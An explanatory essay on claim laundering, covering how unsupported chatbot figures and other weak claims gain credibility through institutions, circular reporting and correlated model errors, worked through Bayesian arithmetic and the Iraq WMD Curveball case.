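# How AI-Generated Claims Gain Credibility Through Trusted Institutions

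## What laundering a claim means

Claim laundering occurs when an unreliable claim gains credibility from the institutions that repeat it, without any new evidence. The claim may start as a rumour, a rough estimate or the output of an AI chatbot. Once it appears in a government report or a newspaper, readers believe it because they trust the publisher, and few can see where it came from. Laundering may be deliberate or accidental.

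In an invented example, an official in a regional transport office asks a chatbot what share of the region's small road bridges have outlived their design life. The chatbot has no data on the region, but it answers "about 30 percent" and adds that the official should check local inspection records. The official, short of time, types "about 30 percent" into a staff memo. Ministry staff who need a number for the transport ministry's annual report find the memo and print "30 percent of small bridges" with a footnote to "internal analysis". A newspaper reporter quotes the ministry. Some months later, analysts at the national audit office want to confirm the ministry's figure, find the newspaper article, and cite it as a second source, even though nobody has counted the bridges.

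The example runs through four steps and sets up a fifth:

1. **Production.** An AI system generates a claim that is false or that nothing supports.
2. **Loss of origin and caveats.** The advice to check the inspection records disappears, then the word "about", and the chatbot drops out of the story altogether.
3. **Adoption by an institution.** The ministry prints the figure under its own name.
4. **Apparent corroboration.** The auditors count the newspaper as a second witness, although the reporter knew only what the ministry had printed.
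5. **Return to AI systems.** The article and the audit are now on the web. Another chatbot can fetch them while composing an answer (engineers call this retrieval) and reply to the original question with two respectable citations.

The figure went through four handoffs between the chatbot and the auditors. A handoff is a point at which a claim passes from one person, document or system to another. At each one, somebody had a chance to ask what the figure was based on.

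### The vocabulary

The chatbot's contribution is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that an AI system presents as fact. Researchers have used the word in different ways. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to anything the original document did not support, even if it happened to be true. As models began answering questions without a source document, researchers increasingly used the word to mean factual error, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

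For laundering, both senses matter. Perhaps 30 percent of the bridges really are too old. The chatbot would then have guessed right, and the ministry would still have printed a number that nobody had grounds for. (The unified definition that Liu and colleagues propose is narrower here: if the chosen standard of truth leaves a claim undecided, the claim does not count as a hallucination.)

At the second step, a claim loses its provenance, the record of where it came from, who or what produced it, and how it changed along the way. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, describes provenance as information that people can use to judge quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Caveat loss happens when a claim is repeated without the hedges, attributions or warnings that qualified it.

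The fourth step has an older name in intelligence work, circular reporting, which means that several reports seem to confirm one another but all come from one origin. NATO's joint intelligence doctrine, AJP-2, warns that this can happen when many agencies re-transmit a report from a single source. Real corroboration needs an independent source, one whose errors have no common cause with those of the first.

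Scholars have their own variant, citation laundering, in which a claim comes to look established because people cite it, although the chain of citations ends in no adequate evidence. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) documents a very large case that began decades before chatbots. For some fifty years, researchers and agencies have repeated that irrigated farming produces 40 percent of the world's crops and takes 70 percent of the fresh water that people withdraw. The team collected 3,693 documents that make either claim or are cited for it, and followed the citations back. Only about 1.5 percent of the cited documents supply original data. Roughly 80 percent of citation paths for the crop figure, and about 60 percent for the water figure, end in a document that either gives the number with no data or source or does not contain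 it at all. At least six citations for the 40 percent figure point to a United Nations water report that does not contain it. The earliest primary source the team could find for the crop figure was a projection of how much of the *grain* supply would have to come from irrigation in 2000, and hardly anyone had cited it.

Both irrigation figures are possible, though. When Puy and colleagues recalculated the two shares from the available models and datasets, the water share ranged from 45 to 90 percent, so 70 percent is plausible and, if anything, a little low. The crop share, which they computed for wheat and maize, ranged from 18 to 50 percent, and four in five simulations fell below 40. Laundering had made two contestable estimates look like settled facts. But citation sometimes added caveats as well as removing them. A hedged statement lost its hedge along 9 percent of the citation paths,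 while an unhedged statement gained one along about 8 percent, so caveat loss should be measured case by case.

The definition of claim laundering requires a test for whether a claim has gained new evidence. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) proposes a strict one for AI agents, systems in which a language model calls on other software to get a task done. Under this test, a step adds support for a proposition only if it brings in a new observation or a new rule of inference whose correctness someone has established externally. In the paper's main example, an agent consults a "risk assessor" tool that is just another language model. The tool returns a guess, "High risk", and the agent's software records it as an observation, on a par with a database lookup. The guess gains credibility only because it passed through an interface that the system trusts.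 The bridge figure gained credibility from the ministry's letterhead in much the same way.

This test is probably too strict for human institutions. Romanchuk and Bondar argue from assumptions about software design and report no measurements, and they would treat a model's output as weak support whatever its track record. If an editor rejects half of the doubtful claims she receives, her approval of one gives readers some evidence for it, even if she has observed nothing new herself. So an institution's approval can be evidence, and its strength depends on what the staff checked.

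### Source, claim and publisher

NATO asks its analysts to give each piece of information two grades. The first is a letter for the source, from A ("completely reliable") to E ("unreliable"), or F if nobody can judge the source. The second is a number for the information itself, from 1 ("confirmed by other sources") to 5 ("improbable"), or 6 if nobody can judge its truth. A probably true item from a usually reliable source gets B2. NATO tells analysts to consider the two grades independently, because even a normally impeccable source is sometimes wrong and an unreliable one is sometimes right. In practice, people find this hard and tend to give matching grades, such as A1 or B2.

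A source's reliability depends on its record, and a claim's credibility depends on how likely it is to be true given everything else known. A publisher's authority is the standing that leads readers to accept what it prints without asking about either. An honest analyst might have graded the chatbot's answer F6, but readers of the annual report can't make that judgment because they can't see that the figure came from a chatbot. They rely on the ministry's authority instead. They take the ministry to be the source, and a reliable one, and they infer that the figure is credible because a ministry would surely not print a number it had not checked.

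The auditors' mistake goes a step further. With a newspaper article, they could raise the figure's grade to 1, the best on the scale, because other sources now appear to confirm it. Circular reporting can fake that grade more easily than any other.

### Accident, deception and plain error

Much of the writing on laundering concerns propaganda. *Information Laundering in the Nordic-Baltic Region* (Carrasco Rodríguez, 2020), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, defines information laundering as a stratagem in which hostile actors pass false or deceitful information through intermediaries who gradually distort it and obscure the original source. The study follows 32 cases and 570 actors through phases borrowed from money laundering. In placement, someone introduces the distorted information. In layering, a network of outlets reworks and spreads it. In integration, legitimate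 media or ordinary social media users accept it. Techniques include repeatedly planting misleading citations and running clusters of websites that endorse one another.

Even here, not everyone involved means harm. Carrasco Rodríguez has a category of "accidental actors", outlets that occasionally carry such material without any likely link to the Kremlin. Arjomand, in *Information Laundering and Globalized Media*, similarly writes that the organisations a claim passes through may be "knowing conspirators or unwitting accomplices". His main example dates from December 1972, when three leading Indian newspapers reproduced a story that the CIA had plotted to assassinate Indira Gandhi, then India's prime minister. Soviet intelligence had planted the story in a Kuwaiti daily with a reputation for moderation and no known Soviet ties, so the Indian editors needed only to trust a respectable foreign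 paper. Communist members of India's parliament then demanded an official inquiry.

The bridge example is accidental laundering, because nobody in it deceives anybody. The money metaphor fits this kind badly, since a money launderer knows what he is hiding and the official with the memo is only in a hurry. Accidental and deliberate laundering can have the same effect on readers, but they need different remedies, because exposing a hostile network does not stop hurried officials from passing on claims. The difference also limits what we can learn from the propaganda studies. Carrasco Rodríguez selected only cases in which official Kremlin media took part, so the study does not show how often institutions launder claims by accident.

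Plain error differs from both. If the official had read the chatbot's answer, doubted it and discarded it, there would have been a hallucination but no laundering. If the memo had read "a chatbot suggests 30 percent, unchecked", and everyone downstream had kept those words, a bad number would have spread without gaining credibility. If the reporter had obtained the inspection records and counted, the figure would have gained evidence, regardless of its origin. Arjomand's test for the doubtful cases in between is how much readers would change their view of a claim if they could see its true source.

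### Why readers trust institutions

Laundered claims are not a reason for readers to stop trusting ministries and newspapers. The philosopher John Hardwig gave the classic argument for such trust in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He observes that nearly everyone believes smoking causes lung cancer, though almost nobody holds the evidence. A person could gather the evidence for one such belief but not for all of them, and someone who insisted on doing so would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred to those who know.

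Hardwig considers two people, A and B. A has evidence for a proposition *p*. B has none, but has good reason to think that A has done the inquiry needed to find out whether *p* is true. B may then rationally believe *p*, even if B could not carry out the inquiry or understand its results. The chain can be longer, as when B relies on C's judgment that A is the person to trust. But B's reasons support A's competence and add nothing to A's evidence for *p*, so a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

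One can object that an expert's word is itself evidence, since people who have done the work are right more often than people who have not. Hardwig disputes this, but his argument holds even if the objection is correct, because B's reasons still depend on A's. If A has no reasons for the claim, B's confidence in it has no basis, even if it was sensible for B to trust A.

Laundering exploits this. Each person in the bridge example had a decent reason to think that the previous one had looked into the matter, but the claim came from a chatbot that had not. The newspaper's editor may well have made sure that the reporter quoted the ministry correctly, and the ministry's writers may well have confirmed that the memo existed and contained the number. Those checks would show only that the claim was copied accurately. The unsupported claim gains credibility because readers assume that somebody also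 checked whether it was true, and they cannot tell from the printed page that nobody did.

### What AI might change

The irrigation figures and the 1972 story show that laundering needs no AI. Whether AI makes it worse is an empirical question, or several.

Chatbots may increase the number of unsupported claims that reach the first handoff. They can supply a figure on any subject in seconds, and they often do so when they should not. OpenAI attributes this partly to how developers grade models, because a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" never does. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites a survey that found at least 46 percent of Americans use AI tools to look for information. A rise in exposed cases would not prove that unsupported claims have become more common, because people find more when they look harder. A better measure is the share of documents that contain such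 claims, compared with the share before chatbots.

A claim can also gain credibility from its form. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for weak evidence that passes as rigorous because of how the output looks. This can happen when an analyst asks an AI system for a statistical method that the data cannot support, and receives neatly formatted regression tables and labelled confidence intervals with no warning. The analyst typically believes the results are sound. Shao suggests that fluency and an authoritative tone may make hallucinations persuasive, but calls the idea speculative until someone tests it. If it is right, editors and reviewers are likely to accept AI-written claims more often than equally weak claims in clumsier human prose.

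A reporter who calls the analyst behind a doubtful number may learn that it was a rough guess, but can't rely on a chatbot to explain where its number came from. When OpenAI's researchers asked a chatbot for the title of a colleague's dissertation, they got three different answers, all wrong. Shao thinks hallucinated content may be harder to challenge because it has no identifiable author. But the irrigation figures had human authors, and it still took a team of nine to reconstruct their origins. A chat log, if someone saves it, is also a better record than most people's memory.

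Answering any of these questions requires knowing which claims came from an AI system. Sometimes an author or institution confirms the source, or a log records it. Otherwise investigators infer it from traces such as fabricated references (citations to works that do not exist) or unsupported citations (citations to real works that do not contain what the author attributes to them). Unsupported citations are weak evidence of AI use, because writers on irrigation were producing them long before chatbots existed.

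## Why repeated reports from one source are not corroboration

The auditors in the bridge example became more confident because a newspaper and a ministry agreed. Agreement between sources is often good evidence. In probability theory, its strength depends on how much more likely the agreement is if the claim is true than if it is false.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose the auditors want to know whether one particular bridge is unsafe. About one small bridge in ten is, so before they hear anything their belief stands at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. An inspector who visits will report "unsafe" with probability 0.8 if the bridge is unsafe and with probability 0.2 if it is sound. Dividing 0.8 by 0.2 gives a likelihood ratio of 4: the report is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence,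 is then a multiplication:

*odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio*

One report raises the odds that a bridge is unsound from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 percent. The probability stays below half, even though the inspector is right four times in five, because sound bridges are so much more common. Among 100 bridges, she would raise 8 true alarms and 18 false ones.

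If three inspectors visit separately and all report "unsafe", the ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The odds become 64 to 9, and belief rises to about 88 percent. This multiplication is valid only if the inspectors are independent.

Now suppose only one inspector visited, and two colleagues copied her form. Once she had written "unsafe", they would write it too with probability 1, whether or not the bridge was dangerous. Each copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and belief that the bridge is dangerous stays at 31 percent.

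Auditors seldom know for certain who copied whom. Suppose a bridge has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, and an inspector who visits will report it unsafe with probability 0.8 if it is unsafe and 0.2 if it is sound. One inspector reports it unsafe, and there is a 50 percent chance that the second skips the visit and copies her. If the bridge is unsafe, his report will match hers with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it is sound, the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A matching report from him therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the two reports together raise the probability that the bridge is unsafe to 40 percent, compared with 64 percent for two independent reports.

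| Chance that report 2 is a copy | Likelihood ratio of report 2 | Belief after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 64% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 57% |
| 20% | 2.3 | 51% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 32% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 31% |

Even a small suspicion of copying makes a second report much weaker evidence. If there is an even chance that the second inspector copied the first, the second report adds almost three quarters less than it would if it were independent. This is because a copied report always repeats a false alarm, which two independent inspectors would rarely both raise.

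Reports can share an error even when nobody copies. Two inspectors who both visit a bridge with the same badly calibrated gauge will make the same mistake, and their agreement is worth less because their readings are not independent.

### When a repeater adds something

The copyists described so far would have repeated anything their source said. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), calls such people non-discriminating reflectors and uses the same arithmetic to show that their agreement adds no evidence. Most people who repeat claims are more selective. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has argued against always dismissing the agreement of people who rely on someone else's word, because they may still judge whether that person is reliable and watch for signs of error.

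The arithmetic supports Lackey to the extent that the judging separates true reports from false ones. Suppose an editor receives the inspector's report, and she prints every true report but rejects half of the false ones. Her decision to print has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, which raises belief in the report from 31 to 47 percent. If she rejects three false reports in four, the ratio is 4, and her approval is as strong evidence as another inspector's visit, even though she never saw the bridge.

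An editor's approval is not stronger evidence just because she rejects most reports. If she prints only one in ten because she is short of space, she prints true and false reports at the same rate, so publication does not make a report more likely to be true. And if two editors both check a report by calling the same press officer, the second approval adds little because it repeats the first check.

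The ministry in the original example would have printed whatever number the memo contained, so its approval had a ratio of 1.

### Merging summaries

Institutions mostly pass on conclusions without the underlying reports, which makes overlaps hard to see. Suppose analyst A has reports 1 and 2 on the bridge, and analyst B has reports 2 and 3. Each pair has a combined likelihood ratio of 16, and each analyst tells the director there is a 64 percent probability that the bridge is unsafe. If the director treats their conclusions as independent, she multiplies the two ratios to get 256 and arrives at 97 percent. But she has counted report 2 twice, and the three reports justify only 88 percent.

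The correction is easiest to see with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. In base 2, each report is worth 2 units of evidence. A has 4 units and B has 4, and the director should add them and subtract the 2 units that they share. That leaves 6, which corresponds to the correct ratio of 64. (She should combine the likelihood ratios and not the two beliefs of 64 percent, because each of those already contains the 10 percent prior.)

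The director can't subtract the shared part unless she knows what it is. If each analyst tells her only "64 percent," she can't tell whether they hold the same two reports (in which case the right answer is 64 percent), share one (88 percent), or share none (97 percent). Intelligence services faced this problem before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when several seemingly separate reports were based on the forged Niger documents.

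Engineers who combine readings from networks of sensors call this data incest. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) applies the idea to online ratings. A diner gives a restaurant a poor rating. A second diner sees it and, partly because of it, also rates the restaurant poorly. The first diner sees the new rating, takes it as confirmation, and posts another bad one. In the bridge example, an inspector who heard a colleague repeat her own report and counted it as new evidence would raise her estimate from 31 to 64 percent without anyone visiting the bridge again.

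Their remedy relies on an administrator who can see the whole network. The administrator draws a graph in which each point is a person at a particular time and each arrow shows a rating reaching someone. The administrator uses the graph to work out whose information each person received, directly or through intermediaries, and then computes the public estimate so that each original contribution counts once.

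Hamdi and Krishnamurthy prove that this works exactly only for some patterns of communication, and they give the condition a network must meet. They also assume that the administrator knows who heard from whom, which a newspaper reader or a ministry official usually does not. When nobody knows the overlap, engineers have cautious rules that, as Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) describe them in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give up some information to protect against counting evidence twice. A director using such a rule might stay at 64 percent, which is too low if the analysts hold different reports, but the rule never overstates the support.

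### How people handle copies

Few people do these sums, but they might still discount copies by instinct. The experiments suggest that they often don't, although they usually could.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate an unknown number and paid them for accuracy. Four computers each produced a noisy reading of it. In the correlated version, participants saw computer A's reading directly, plus reports from three intermediaries, each of whom had averaged A's reading with that of one other computer. Participants knew this, so they could undo the averaging. If A's reading was 200 and the other three were each 100, participants would see 200, 150, 150 and 150. A person who averaged these numbers at face value would get 162.5 instead of 125, the average of the underlying readings, because A's reading is included in all four.

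Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for someone who corrects fully, to 1, for someone who averages the reports naively. The median score among the 47 people in the correlated version was 0.68, which in this invented case means an estimate of about 150. Among 47 others who received uncorrelated signals, the median was 0.05, so the task itself was not confusing. In another version with higher stakes, average earnings nearly doubled, but the median was still 0.65.

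In a simpler version of the task, the median score fell to 0.00. Most participants in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (published online in 2017) had the computational skills to get the answer right, and directing their attention to the correlation had large effects on their beliefs. But scores varied widely even in the simpler version, with a standard deviation of 0.79, so some participants were far off despite the median of zero.

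*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) compared two kinds of agreement among articles. In a true consensus, several articles reached the same conclusion from independent primary sources. In a false consensus, they all relied on a single primary source. Across four experiments, participants were equally confident in both kinds of consensus.

This is weaker evidence of a mistake than the number task, because there is no formula for how confident a reader should be after four articles. Participants may have wondered whether the "independent" experts had all used the same data. They may also have reasoned, as in the filtering argument, that if four journalists each chose to quote the same expert, that expert was probably a good one. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes tested the first possibility in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* (2022). They found the illusion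 when it was unclear whether the primary sources were independent. When the researchers made the independence clear, participants gave more weight to a true consensus than to a false one.

The experiments suggest that people discount copies when the dependence is simple and visible. Laundering hides the dependence, so readers outside the experiments are probably worse at discounting copies than the participants were.

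### A second opinion from another model

A cautious official might ask a second chatbot to check what the first one told her. The chatbots' agreement can mislead her even if neither copied the other. Developers train language models on much of the same text, often with similar methods, so both chatbots can make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using the recorded answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 percent on the second. Random picking would give 33 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors. So did more accurate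 models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

How much a second model's agreement should raise confidence in an answer depends on how often both models go wrong on the same questions and how often they then choose the same wrong answer. If two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they are 12 times as likely to agree when the first model is right as when it is wrong (0.8 divided by 0.2 × 1/3). The ratio drops to 6.7 if they choose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, and to 2.5 if the second model also fails on 60 percent of the questions that the first one fails on. In that last case, agreement would raise confidence in the first model's answer from 80 percent to about 91 percent, compared with 98 percent if the errors were unrelated.

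Asking a second model can still be useful, but much less so than the official thinks. The leaderboard figures may slightly overstate the problem, because if the answer key is wrong on some questions, good models will agree on an answer that counts as an error. However, the benchmark questions have only a few possible answers, and the study does not show how often models invent the same unsupported figure in free text.

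Newer measurements also find strong dependence, but the amount varies with the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge which of two answers is better. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among judges from Google's Gemini family alone. Using judges from different companies therefore did not make their errors more independent on that test. Mixing stronger and weaker judges did, but greater independence did not always make the majority vote more accurate.

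A formula that Shao and colleagues take from the statistics of expert judgment gives a sense of scale. For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, *k* sources whose errors have correlation ρ are worth *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.42, six judges are worth about two, and no number of them can be worth more than 2.4. (Votes are not normally distributed estimates, so this is only a rough guide.)

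The correlation looks higher still for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper contrasts this correlation with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. Some of the 0.77 also arises because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

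*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports at least one exception. Across 62 tasks, the deviations of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12, while a cluster of other leading models averaged 0.90. In the forecasting study, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. The model versions and scoring methods differ, but the gap is wide enough that calling two models independent requires evidence from the kind of task at hand.

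Even when every model gives the same answer, it can be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six more, 36 of them did. Those models are old now, but newer and better models will not necessarily differ more, since Kim and colleagues found more shared error among more accurate models.

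*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) considers the extreme case in which all the models get information about the truth only through one shared representation (the same internal encoding of the problem). It proves that adding more models then cannot push the error rate below a certain floor, and that no statistic of their answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one, so someone has to examine the evidence by another route.

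Asking the same model again comes close to this case. If the model has learned a falsehood, it may repeat it every time, and the repetitions have a likelihood ratio near 1. Asking again can expose some guesses, as when OpenAI's researchers got three different titles for one dissertation, but a consistent answer may still be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that found little variety in a single model's output, and changing the prompt or the setting that controls randomness did not fix this.

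If the second model finds and reads the bridge's inspection records, however, it adds evidence that the first one lacked, and the official can then rely on the records themselves.

### Duplicated documents as evidence for AI systems

AI systems that answer questions from retrieved documents also have to weigh sources, and many web documents are copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9 percent had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The true share is higher, since the sample omitted many of the matching articles.

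The team then tested whether models that judge claims treat copies as confirmation. They wrote false claims about invented people, so the models could judge the claims only from the reports. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, accepted 6 percent of the claims after one report and 71 percent after three identical reports under different outlets' names. The rate for Microsoft's phi4 rose from 21 to 90 percent. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story did not significantly change either model's rate.

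By contrast, acceptance by Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 64 to 76 percent with three copies, which was not statistically significant. The note reduced acceptance to zero, which was an overcorrection. Three reprints are worth one report, so acceptance should have returned to about 64 percent. The model also rejected true claims about the invented people. When the three reports used different wording, it accepted every false claim, though different wording does not prove independent reporting.

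Repeating a claim can also influence AI models more than the credibility of its source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on pairs of conflicting claims from fictional sources. The models generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. Additional training reduced this repetition bias by up to 79 percent.

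Some models do much better when the text spells out who relied on whom. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) measured how far different kinds of support shifted a model's choice between two conflicting accounts. For the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report moved choices by 2 percentage points. A second speaker who relied on the same observation moved them by 5.7 points, and giving that speaker a separate observation moved them by 58.7. This is roughly the right pattern, but it may not carry over to other settings. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, separate observations had a 42-point effect in this test but an effect of less than 1 point in another part of the same benchmark.

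Medical research is a harder and more realistic case because one clinical trial often produces several papers. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a report of a migraine drug trial, a later analysis of the same trial, and a report of a different trial. The model correctly identified which paper came from an independent study all ten times it was asked. But when asked in a separate session to weigh the later analysis as evidence, it marked that paper as independent corroboration all five times. The results were the same for two other medical topics. The model handled exact repeats correctly, so its mistake came from the second paper having its own title and findings.

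On each of two further topics, telling GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial reduced the error from four times in five to none, and the model still gave credit to the independent trials. Two smaller open-weight models kept making the error every time. The sample is only a handful of topics, but like Enke and Zimmermann's participants, GPT-5.5 could identify the dependence between reports but did not account for it until someone drew attention to it.

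Shao and colleagues ran the test closest to the bridge arithmetic. They gave each model six reports, three from each of two sources, along with the prior, the reliability of the reports and the exact degree of dependence, so Bayes' rule determined the right answer. Three agreeing, fully dependent reports from one source should have counted as one. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.9, Qwen2.5 as 3.4 and Google's Gemma 3 as 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the exact answer in nearly every case, including when the reports were only partly dependent.

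As a simple remedy, the researchers also told the models to count each source once. This helped Haiku when the reports were copies or nearly so, but made it worse when they were close to independent. Opus and Sol had already been right without the instruction, and it made them worse whenever the later reports contained any new information. The rule therefore works well for copies, but it discards useful information when a source has made several separate observations.

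Opus and Sol had an advantage over auditors and newspaper readers because their prompt specified how the reports depended on one another. In a follow-up, the researchers replaced some of the numbers with a verbal description of the dependence. Both models still adjusted in the right direction, but their answers matched the full-information result in only 319 and 435 of 998 cases, down from all 998.

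## How circular reporting misled intelligence agencies

Intelligence analysts often have to weigh reports without knowing how those reports depend on one another. The American assessment of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion is an unusually well-documented example. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative kind of joint assessment, stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no active programmes, and the only chemical weapons they recovered dated from before the 1991 Gulf War. The presidential commission that investigated the failure, usually called the WMD Commission, concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments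 about these weapons.

The commission's staff read the classified reports and interviewed people who had handled them, so they could trace individual claims from an informant to a speech at the United Nations. Circular reporting was only part of what they found. *Case Study*, the commission's chapter on Iraq, puts much of the blame on a fixed assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons, which led analysts to accept weak evidence and explain away evidence that contradicted the assumption. Analysts also didn't see that some reports depended on others, which made the weak evidence look stronger than it was.

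### How a common origin stays hidden

Agencies hide their informants' identities to protect them and their families. CIA officers warned in early 2003 that if one Iraqi informant were exposed, the family he had left behind would be killed. But an analyst who doesn't know who the sources are can't tell whether five reports come from five people or from one. According to the WMD Commission, most CIA reports gave analysts no way to find out, and their descriptions of sources were often too vague to help. One report described a former US ambassador as "a contact with excellent access who does not have an established reporting record". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that agency policies directed or encouraged officers writing reports to leave out relevant details about sources.

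An informant is even harder to identify when a report comes from a foreign service, which usually withholds the name, partly because it fears leaks. If three services unknowingly use the same informant and exchange their conclusions, each may take the other two as confirmation. The WMD Commission thought that sharing both reports and finished analysis in this way was one reason Western services seemed so united about Iraq.

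Agencies also restrict information to people with a specific need for it. CIA operations officers, who deal with informants, shared some of their doubts about an important source with CIA analysts but generally not with analysts elsewhere. The operations officers did not know how heavily the analysts relied on him.

Agencies also reuse their own assessments. The officials who drafted the October 2002 estimate had about three weeks and began by taking language from existing papers. During the same period, the president was getting short articles on Iraq in his daily intelligence briefing. The commission concluded that a steady run of articles could feel like mounting confirmation even when they all came from one source. When a senior official asked a follow-up question, the answer often became another article, which could make the topic seem more important to the briefing's other readers.

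### Curveball

The informant whose family was at risk was codenamed Curveball. He was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, where the country's foreign intelligence service questioned him. (The American inquiries call it only a foreign service.) The Germans would not let the Americans question him directly, and sent their debriefings to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's agency for human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT distributed almost 100 reports in which Curveball described mobile factories for biological weapons. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they were just a "conduit" and that checking him was the analysts' job.

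Over the next two years, the agencies' wording became steadily more confident:

| Date | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Joint intelligence report | "credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq has produced biological agents, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | CIA weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | CIA director George Tenet, to Senate committees | "we know" that Iraq has developed mobile production |
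| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | Iraq "has" biological weapons (high confidence), with mobile facilities attributed to multiple sources |

Three other informants had reported mobile facilities, so "multiple sources" was literally true. But each had supplied only a single report, and there were reasons to doubt all three. One was another asylum seeker, who took back his story in October 2003. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The CIA and a foreign service judged him a fabricator, and Defense HUMINT issued a warning notice in May 2002. However, nobody withdrew his report or attached the notice to it, and by July analysts were using the report again. The last informant described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars, but a foreign service refused to identify the person who had supplied his information.

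This was false corroboration, but not necessarily circular reporting. The WMD Commission does not suggest that these informants copied Curveball, and CIA investigators later concluded that he had no connection with the exile group. Bad sources can agree without a common origin, particularly when analysts are looking for a certain kind of story and are more willing to believe people who tell it.

A CIA memo of December 2002 listed further reasons to believe Curveball. Technical intelligence had confirmed that buildings he described existed. But a man who had worked at those sites would have described them correctly whether or not anyone made weapons there, so the confirmation barely changed the odds that anyone did. A CIA officer argued at the time that such details showed only that he had been to the place. The memo also noted that American contractors had built a working version of his design,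 which showed that such a factory was possible. Military documents found by UN inspectors discussed mobile fermentation. These were better evidence because they did not depend on his word, though they showed only that someone had considered the idea.

Some of the support for Curveball's claims was circular. In 2001 several foreign services met and judged the core of his reporting reliable. Unless they had other sources, they were all judging the same man's statements. One service later reaffirmed the verdict but would not give details of anyone who might corroborate him. Then, in spring 2003, coalition troops in Iraq found two trailers that the CIA took for the mobile factories he had described. When officials showed Curveball photographs, he pointed out components like those in his account. The trailers thus seemed to confirm his story, even though their identification rested partly on his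 word. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the post-war search for weapons, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

### The warnings that did not travel

Doubts about Curveball began early. An American officer who met him in May 2000 thought he had a hangover, and noticed that he spoke excellent English although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the German service told him over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be making things up, and that the service would deny this if asked. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the case for Iraqi biological weapons had plenty of other support.

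In December the CIA held a heated meeting about Curveball. An operations officer argued that nobody had properly vetted him and that the agency should not rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated by another source. The official who wrote the summary sided mostly with the analyst. He opened with the reasons to believe Curveball and mentioned only later that the German service might be lowering its assessment of him.

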